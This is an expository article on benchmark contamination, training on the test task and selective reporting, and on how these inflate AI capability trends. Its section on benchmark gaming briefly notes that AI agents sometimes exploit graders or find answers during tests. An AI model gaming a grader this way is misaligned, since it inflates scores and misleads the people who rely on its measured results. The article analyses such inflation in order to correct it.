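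Most of these experiments also could not have detected shallow generalisation. Bordt and colleagues measured inflation as the difference between small models' scores on leaked and unleaked questions from the same benchmarks, so any gain that spread to the unleaked questions would have cancelled out. Schaeffer and colleagues did check for spreading by rewording the problems or changing their numbers, and the contaminated models' scores fell to almost zero. But those models were tiny and had memorised exact text. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models at least 20 times larger on new versions of the questions with a strong model's worked solutions, and the gains did spread. The contamination paradox is therefore a reason to worry less about old copies in pretraining data, but it provides little evidence about near-copies in post-training data.

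How much contamination raises a score also depends on how testers sample the model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding ordinary randomness to the choice of each token roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution. Verbatim memory therefore helps less on newer benchmarks that require long answers than on older ones that require a single letter.

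### Tests that use training cut-off dates

Few developers publish their training data, so outside researchers have relied on dates. A model whose data ends in September 2021 should not have seen a question written in 2022. If it does much better on older questions of equal difficulty, contamination is a likely reason.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, applied this idea to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had that cut-off. They took 6,738 Codeforces problems from before it and 1,378 from after, and counted how often each problem's name appeared in public GitHub projects. Among the older problems, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after adjusting for difficulty. Its odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% (an odds ratio of 1.045) with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of mentions. Among the newer problems there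 was no such relationship. The estimated odds ratio was 1.000, with a 95% interval from 0.986 to 1.014, so the smaller sample alone doesn't explain why the relationship vanished.

Roberts and colleagues also tried Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program to solve. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cut-off. Because these results were all the same, they can't be used to test the effect of GitHub mentions. Roberts and colleagues warn that something else may have changed at the same time as the cut-off. On Codeforces, for example, test-case inputs became longer after it.

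*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks published between 2009 and 2023. The models ranged from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and included several open models. In 136 of the 192 combinations, the dataset was older than the model's training data. The models beat a trivial baseline, which always gives the most common answer, significantly more often on these older datasets than on newer ones. The newer datasets do not seem to have been harder, because the accuracy of a conventional model trained specifically for each task did not correlate with the task's release year. In 51 combinations, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not produce examples of the task when asked. The model significantly beat the baseline in only one of these.

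Li and Flanigan also provide some of the most direct evidence that contamination made a trend too steep. Later versions of GPT-3 could reproduce examples from more of the datasets and scored higher on old ones. Between two of the versions, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on newer ones, which a general improvement would not easily explain. On Spider, which tests writing database queries, the number of outputs that exactly matched the published answers rose from version to version and closely tracked accuracy. A better model would also produce more exact matches because it is right more often, but these matches included table names that the prompt had not mentioned, which suggests memorization.

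Li and Flanigan suspect that some of the leaks came from user inputs. GPT-3 models did unusually well on FOMC, a dataset that was officially newer than their training data but that its creators had tried on GPT-3 before publishing it. However, Li and Flanigan define contamination broadly to include any examples of the task, which overlaps with training on the test task. The models also date from 2020 to 2023, so the study cannot show whether the bias kept growing afterwards.

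### BenchChecker and the shrinking loss

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to 2025. They developed BenchChecker, a two-stage test of whether a model has likely trained on the solution to a bug-fixing task.

The repository test asks whether the model has seen the project. It selects snippets that recur within the project, cuts each one off just before a rare word that the context does not give away, and checks whether the model can supply that word. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would guess right with probability P₀. The chance that it would guess at least k out of n words is

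p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With P₀ = 0.1, six hits in 20 attempts would happen by luck about 1% of the time. BenchChecker also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

The patch test compares the repair with the project's code from just before the model's training cut-off, to check whether the repair was still there. If the comparison is inconclusive, it inserts that code into the buggy program and runs the benchmark's own tests. A task counts as contaminated if it passes both stages. Wu and colleagues tried BenchChecker on three open models with known training data. Given one contaminated and one clean task, it would rank the contaminated one higher about nine times in ten.

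Wu and colleagues then applied the method to public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from 12 Python projects. The repository test flagged every project for every closed model, so for those models they removed tasks based on the patch test alone. GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 22.4% of all the tasks but only 12.9% of those that remained, a relative loss of 42.5%. For Doubao-Seed, a Chinese model from May 2025, the relative loss was 5.2%. They concluded that newer models generalise better and depend less on memory.

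However, relative losses tend to shrink as scores rise, even if nothing else changes. The published counts can be used to check how much this matters and whether the remaining tasks were simply harder. The last column below shows what each model would have scored on the remaining tasks if it had solved the same share as before at each of the benchmark's four difficulty levels.

| Model | Release | All tasks | Remaining tasks | Relative loss | Loss in points | Expected from difficulty |
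|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 44.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 9.3 | 60.2% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 68.7% |

In percentage points, the loss was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and GPT-5's was only about two points smaller than GPT-4's. Much of the decline in relative loss comes from dividing by a larger score. Suppose the removed tasks were easier than the remaining ones by the same amount for every model, measured on the S-shaped curve that capability indexes use. If that amount is set to match GPT-4, a model that did as well as GPT-5 on the removed tasks would have a relative loss of about 19%. So roughly 70% of the fall from 42.5% to 10.3% would occur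 even if the models relied on memory just as much.

The remaining tasks were also harder. Bugs that would take a person one to four hours to fix made up 8% of the full benchmark but about 14% of the remaining tasks. This shift accounts for about a quarter of the points GPT-4 lost and more than half of those Doubao-Seed lost. The remaining tasks may also differ in ways the difficulty labels miss, because BenchChecker keeps a task mainly when programmers have since removed or rewritten the repair. Code that people keep rewriting may be harder to fix for reasons unrelated to memorization. Testing a model that had seen none of the projects could show whether it is, but the study didn't include one.

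Some of the decline remains after allowing for the ceiling. Wu and colleagues list 15 models by release date. For the earliest four, the odds of solving a removed task were 2.1 to 2.4 times the odds of solving a remaining one, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 times for the latest four. Either better generalisation or contamination of the remaining tasks would explain this. Newer models may have seen repairs for the remaining tasks in old copies of the projects or in online discussions, which BenchChecker does not cover. The gap would then narrow because scores were inflated on both groups of tasks.

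The 128 Java tasks that Wu and colleagues used from Multi-SWE-bench show no clear decline. Llama 4, the newest model on the list, had the largest relative loss, 56%. But that figure is based on four solved tasks out of 58, and all the models' counts are similarly small.

The effect on the trend is modest. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose by 49 points on all of SWE-bench Verified and by 52 on the remaining tasks. If BenchChecker's sorting is right, contamination made progress on this benchmark look slightly slower than it was. Shah's objection to Scher's estimate implies the opposite.

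### The AIME 2025 shift test

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for a jump in scores after the publication of one benchmark. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong school students. MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, served as the comparison. All the models in the sample came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on it, but only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation

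logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · L + error

where L is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for earlier ones. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. If leaked questions had helped the later models, they would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ would be positive.

Using 90 models, they found a positive γ (p = 0.15) and concluded that there was no clear evidence of contamination, although modest effects were possible. The result is weak evidence in either direction. The estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so the 95% interval extends from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. A test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the true shift were about twice the estimated one.

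Even a much larger test of this design would miss some kinds of contamination. A model released in March 2025 counts as late even though its developers had probably finished collecting data before the contest, and including such models weakens any measured effect. Near-copies of the problems may have been online before the contest, so earlier models could have benefited too. If later models' MATH-500 scores are also more inflated, the equation predicts higher AIME scores for them, which hides inflation on AIME. On the other hand, γ could be positive even if no model had seen a question from the contest. Many of the later models had reasoning training, which may help more with AIME's harder problems than with MATH-500, where strong models already score close to the maximum.

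## Training for the kind of task the benchmark sets

Developers can train a model for the kind of task a benchmark sets without showing it any of the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and defines it as any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. The paper does not treat this as cheating, since people want models to answer questions, not just continue web text. But developers did much more of it from late 2023 onward, so its effect on scores depends on a model's release date.

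### How developers prepare a model

The usual version of MMLU lists four possible answers, and the model must give the letter of the right one. A model may have learned the answer but been trained on few questions in this format. Small models are especially prone to choosing A whatever the question. A model that does this scores about 25%, the same as guessing, and training on unrelated multiple-choice questions can raise its score a lot.

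The most direct way to provide this practice is to mix instruction-tuning examples into the pretraining text. Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were all trained this way. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of sources for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing benchmark results for different mixtures. This can prepare a model for a test even if nobody sets out to add exam-style text, because developers will tend to pick a mixture with more quiz pages if it scores higher.

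*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives an explicit method for this kind of selection. The method ranks documents by similarity to benchmark examples, trains a fast classifier to extend the ranking to the whole corpus, and keeps the top 10% of the text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Post-training changed too. In early and mid-2023, developers mostly tuned chat models to give answers people preferred, and Meta's report on Llama 2 included no benchmark results for the chat versions. Later, developers tuned chat models explicitly for benchmarks.

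Competition is a likely reason. MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, both counted towards the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking that the AI platform Hugging Face started in 2023. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) describe such rankings as a game in which each developer has a model of unknown quality and decides how much effort to spend on raising its benchmark score. They prove that under ordinary testing the game has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only its own. In this simplified game, no set of effort levels is stable, so there is no reason to expect the resulting score inflation to remain constant from year to year.

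### The comparison of 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining only. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and all but one dated from October 2022 to June 2024. To compare older and newer models with the same pretraining compute, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

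A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches cₑ, and above that point accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. An efficiency estimate based on these scores would count this advantage as algorithmic progress.

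The estimated θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same material, with three passes through it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Even the mathematics training came to only about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the two trillion used to pretrain Llama 2.

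After this practice, the newer models scored 0.5 points below the older ones on MMLU, and the two groups were within 0.5 points of each other on GSM8K. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gap closed mostly because the older models improved, and some that had been guessing gained more than ten points. The newer models gained relatively little, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice.

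The exact dividing date mattered little. Whether the models were split at September 2023 or January 2024, newer ones led by 6 to 7 points on MMLU and 15 to 16 on GSM8K, and practice reduced these gaps to 1.4 points or less. Dividing the models by language gave a similar result. Models trained on both Chinese and English beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal practice removed that advantage too. Release date therefore seems to matter here mainly because it correlates with how developers chose their data.

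The training settings could have favoured older models. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model. Fine-tuning at the standard rate made several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, worse, so the researchers gave those models a lower rate. As a further check on MMLU, they tried five learning rates on the newer models and kept the best result for each, while leaving the older models at their original rates. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead.

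### Why memorised questions are an unlikely cause

If training on practice material explains the gap, giving that training to only some of the older models should create a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model above a minimum size and fine-tuned the copy once on the practice material. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The larger gap makes sense if some newer models had not had such training. When both groups then received the full training on practice material, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

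Practice can therefore produce a gap that large, but so might leaked questions. To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Testers normally score both by the cloze method, which doesn't show the model a list of options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most likely one as its choice. In this format, older and newer models with equal compute differed by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Practice on the MMLU material reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 0.9.

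The questions and correct answers were the same in both formats, so if newer models had memorised them, they should have done better in the cloze format too. All 56 models also came out after both benchmarks, which date from 2018 and 2019, so the older ones could have seen the questions too. In the reverse experiment, switching MMLU to cloze scoring shrank the newer models' lead from about 7 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8. On this evidence, newer models score higher on MMLU mainly because they are better at multiple choice, and they may know no more about the subjects than older models trained with the same compute.

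The case is less complete for GSM8K, which has no multiple-choice format to remove. Hugging Face's leaderboard team reported that some instruction-tuning sets included GSM8K data, so leaks could have contributed to the 19-point gap. But the older models caught up after fine-tuning on new practice problems, which would not have given them leaked answers. Leaks could account for much of the gap only if the newer models forgot the answers during fine-tuning or if the practice problems closely resembled the test questions. Such a resemblance would be soft contamination, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice.

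GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, provides another check because its creators restrict access to the test set to prevent leaks. Newer models still led by 1.4 points, and practice on this kind of task removed nearly all of that lead. Keeping questions secret may therefore do little to prevent this kind of inflation.

### What practice does to the trend

To measure the effect on apparent progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the highest accuracy that any model had reached with a given amount of pretraining compute or less. They plotted this line once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. Giving the models equal practice reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Most of the apparent progress in accuracy per unit of compute between November 2023 and mid-2024 therefore disappeared.

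These factors compare areas on a graph of accuracy, so a yearly rate of algorithmic progress cannot be divided by them. A different experiment in the study shows more directly how practice affects the compute needed for a fixed score. The researchers refitted the equation to only the older models at several points during fine-tuning. At the start, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pretraining compute. After 64,000 practice questions, this fell 23-fold, to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On GSM8K, the compute needed fell 17-fold after 320,000 problems. A researcher tracking the least pretraining compute needed to pass a low threshold could mistake this for a large improvement in pretraining methods. The effect should be smaller at higher thresholds, which only models that already beat guessing can reach.

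How the bias changes afterwards depends on whether the benefit of practice levels off. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that it does, and that after enough practice a model's earlier preparation no longer affects its score. If so, preparation inflates the trend on a benchmark while it spreads among developers, and stops doing so once all new models are fully prepared. The newer models gained little from extra practice, which suggests that many were already close to that point on MMLU by 2024. A benchmark with an unfamiliar format could restart the process, since its first scores would come from unprepared models.

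The comparison also misses one kind of progress. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, and the two used similar pretraining compute, roughly 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ FLOP. An estimate based on training compute would therefore find almost no improvement. But the newer model has about a ninth as many parameters, so it needs far less computation per token it generates. It also trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20. By that rule, it should have scored lower than a better-balanced model with the same compute. Its similar performance suggests that something else in its training had improved.

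### Correcting a trend by equal fine-tuning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Applied to a benchmark trend, the remedy has four steps:

1. Collect practice material that sets the same kind of task as the benchmark but contains none of its questions.
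2. Fine-tune every model in the trend on all of it, for the same number of passes, and check that the settings suit each model.
3. Test the fine-tuned models on the benchmark.
4. Fit the trend to the new scores and compare its slope with the original one.

The second step, fine-tuning the 56 models, took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, compared with about 400 hours for all the testing. Fine-tuning also requires access to the models' weights, or parameters. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models, so researchers cannot easily correct a trend that includes those models. Many benchmarks also no longer come with training questions.

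The choice of practice material also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Giving all models the same material is fair only if it suits them equally well, and a poor choice could leave some underprepared.

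### Whether equal practice erases real differences

Fine-tuning could also make models look alike by teaching the weaker ones what the stronger ones had already learned. But after fine-tuning, older models with more pretraining compute still did better on MMLU. The differences unrelated to compute shrank, and the share of the variation in accuracy that compute explained rose from 63% to 95%.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models before and after. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks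 agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

They also measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, the rankings on this measure before fine-tuning closely matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The differences that remained after fine-tuning therefore existed before it. But the differences that disappeared may also have been real. If one model had been better at mathematics and another at medicine, training both in each subject could also have made the rankings more alike.

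This objection matters more for GSM8K than for MMLU. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model some mathematics as well as the test's format, so the older models may have become better at mathematics. The 19-point gap could then reflect a real advantage that was easy to copy. On MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared under cloze scoring without any fine-tuning, so if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge, most of that lead was inflation.

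Real progress is also harder to rule out on GSM8K than on MMLU, because the estimate is less precise. In a second analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' advantage was unrelated to practice. Their estimates were −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% intervals extend up to 1.4 points on MMLU and about 6 on GSM8K, so as much as a third of the GSM8K gap could have had causes other than practice.

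Equal practice was less effective on some harder benchmarks. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between older and newer models with the same compute. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from MATH.

| Benchmark | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
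| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The researchers had reused their original practice material, in which most questions had four options. When they cut MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Mismatched practice material therefore explains part of the gap that had remained on MMLU-Pro after practice. The researchers suspect that a mismatch also explains part of the remaining gap on MATH Level 5, whose problems contain more mathematical typesetting than the practice problems, but they did not test this. Some of the remaining gap may be real progress.

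### Post-trained and newer models

The 56 models had no post-training and are small by current standards. The largest of those trained after November 2023 had 20 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models from the same period. The newer models scored 6.3 points higher on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but giving all the models the same training on benchmark-like data reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7 points. The initial gaps were slightly smaller than those among the base models, probably because even the older chat models had been trained on some benchmark-like data during instruction tuning.

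Wang and Heckel extended the idea to reasoning training, which can also prepare a model for a test. They compared two Qwen2.5-Math base models, released in 2024, with versions that various groups had fine-tuned to reason about mathematics. They used two stages of reinforcement learning instead of collecting practice material. The model first practised on a single question with a known answer, which taught it the format. It then attempted each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, and the training rewarded its most frequent answer without revealing the correct one. The first stage can be essential. On a medical benchmark, a model that skipped it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

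This method is faster than ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K with a very small model, it took 6.6 times as long as testing the model, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large set of problems. It also seems to work on questions the model hasn't practised. When Wang and Heckel used only half of MATH500 for practice, models did almost equally well on the other half. The method is unsuitable for programming because it relies on a majority vote, which is meaningless when two correct programs rarely look the same.

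Before this training, the fine-tuned versions of the larger Qwen model led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the gap nearly disappeared. Without it, a base Llama model with three billion parameters scored only 0.6% on MATH500, compared with 50.0% for its fine-tuned version. After both were trained this way, the base model scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version 46.3%.

Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves, but the earlier scores, both for Llama and for the 27-point average, came from other groups' papers, so different test settings could explain part of the change. The objection about erasing real differences is also stronger here, because rewarding a base model for its answers to mathematics problems resembles the training that produced the fine-tuned versions. Each comparison is between a model and its own base version, so the results do not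 show how inflation changed with release date.

One group of models still beat the base models after equal practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained these versions on the output of its much stronger R1 model. Wang and Heckel take the result as a sign that distillation from a strong model can improve reasoning, not just familiarity with the task. Their tests may have understated the advantage, because they limited answers to 3,072 tokens and models trained to reason at length can need more.

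## Selective reporting and other benchmark gaming

Developers also decide which version of a model to submit, which results to publish and how to run each test. Benchmark gaming is any choice in training, submission or reporting that raises a score more than it improves the ability the score is meant to measure. This isn't necessarily dishonest. A team that tries ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best is doing ordinary engineering, but its published score will usually be a little too high. AI agents, which use tools to work through tasks in many steps, sometimes exploit a grader or find answers during a test, which inflates scores whether or not the developer intended it.

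### Publishing the best of many variants

Near the end of training, a developer often has several candidate versions of a model, trained with slightly different data or settings. Suppose they are all equally able, and their benchmark scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a 500-question benchmark, luck in answering could produce about that much noise at a score of 70%. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the expected inflation depends on the number of variants:

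| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation (points) | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

Reporting only the best of several variants inflates a score by the same arithmetic as picking the best of many competing models, except that one developer makes the choice before anyone else sees the scores. This changes the slope of a trend only if the usual number of variants changes. A rise from 5 to 20 variants over three years would add about 0.5 points a year. The first few variants matter most, so the distortion is largest when developers first start selecting this way. Luck alone can't add very much, though, since inflating a score by 8 points would take more than 10,000 variants.

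As with competing models, part of the winning variant's lead usually reflects real ability. Rerunning the same benchmark removes only some of the rest of the lead, because the variant may happen to suit those particular questions and will suit them again.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site gives each model i a strength π and assumes that it beats model j with probability

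P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

It then converts the strengths into scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, leaving out ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many anonymous variants and published a score for only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

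To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the practice. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary in the same paper.

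The operators, now a company called Arena, replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, a developer that tested 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes gained about 11 points, and the gain shrank toward zero as new votes came in. Arena also noted that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to find a variant that users really prefer.

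The published figures show where the two sides differ. The copies' margins of error were about 21 points, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about 11. A 17-point gap between them is therefore unremarkable. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible with several times as many votes. But the simulated gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of 27. Voting noise is much smaller than that, so most of this gain must come from real differences in how much users like the variants.

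Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick they had listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. They also promised to add the version that people could download. Users may well have preferred the customised model's answers, but the score was not for the model Meta had released.

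Arena still allows developers to test several variants privately. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes. The rules also require models that get early public access on the site to be identical to the ones later released. New votes correct scores that were high by luck, but a variant chosen to please Arena's users keeps its advantage.

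### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can gain in the same way by testing one model on many benchmarks and publishing only the favourable results. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks, each with 2 points of noise, and reports the 10 on which the model did best compared with expectations. The reported scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A capability index that relies on published results can then be too high as well. Organisations that choose the benchmarks and run the tests themselves avoid this problem.

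*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists several launch announcements that feature tests outsiders cannot see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal software benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but published neither the tasks nor any competitor's score. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. However, internal tests don't always favour the company that made them. Meta's 2026 launch page *Muse Spark 1.3* includes an internal instruction-following test on which the new model ranked behind both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

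Developers also change which public benchmarks they report, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken. Readers who see only launch announcements would have trouble telling whether a developer dropped a benchmark because it was faulty or because the results were poor.

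### Tools, effort and scoring

Even with one model and one benchmark, the tester makes many choices that can affect the score. Soofi S, a model from a German team, first scored 9.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The team's test software had been cutting off long answers before the model finished. When the team allowed longer answers and removed a stopping rule, the same model scored 79.4%.

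That was a mistake, but legitimate settings can also change scores a lot. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* reports that the first Muse Spark model scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when Artificial Analysis tested it in its ordinary reasoning mode. Meta reported 58% for a mode that does more work on each question. Sampling rules have a similar effect. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, so a score that counts any success is much higher than one based on a single attempt.

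Agent benchmarks give the tester even more choices, including the software through which the model acts, its time limit and whether it can retry. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had. OpenAI had used a different setup, and Reiter thought this was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

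Four model launches in early September 2026 show how confusing benchmark reporting can become. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the companies' published results. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, the launch scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google and Meta had taken their competitors' scores from a public leaderboard, and several numbers reappeared unchanged from one company's table to the next, so the scores did not come from one controlled experiment.

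The mismatch is clearest on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. The table combines the scores on Meta's page with those from Anthropic's launch, which the software company Vellum reproduced.

| Model | Anthropic's figures | Meta's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | not listed | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

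Fable may well be better than Muse Spark on this benchmark, even though its headline score is 18 points lower. Fable beat Opus 5 in Anthropic's test, and Opus 5 narrowly beat Muse Spark in Meta's. The same Opus 5 model scored 23 points higher in Meta's table than in Anthropic's. Marie suggests that the companies used different benchmark versions, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

The scoring rule alone can change which model ranks first. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Meta scored Opus 5 at 68.3% and Muse Spark at 66.9% when it awarded partial credit. When it counted only completed tasks, Muse Spark led by 32.0% to 31.4%.

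These choices make a trend too steep if setups become more favourable over time. A launch table can exaggerate the latest gain in the same way, by comparing a new model run with the newest tools and the highest effort to older results for its competitors. Some developers try to be fair. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* used the higher of each competitor's own published score and Meta's reproduction.

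### Training on material made from the test

Developers can also train on a benchmark's own questions. On Chatbot Arena, a company that serves its own model receives every question users ask that model, while other companies could request only a fifth of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about 20% of all Arena data. Old questions are useful for training because many are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the next month.

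Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Cohere model on three mixtures, in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from the arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with the 30% mixture and 49.9% with the 70% mixture. Accuracy on MMLU went from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over. Arena objected that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge is different from live voting by people. The experiment shows that training on arena data can help a model on arena-style questions, but it doesn't measure how much any company gained on the leaderboard.

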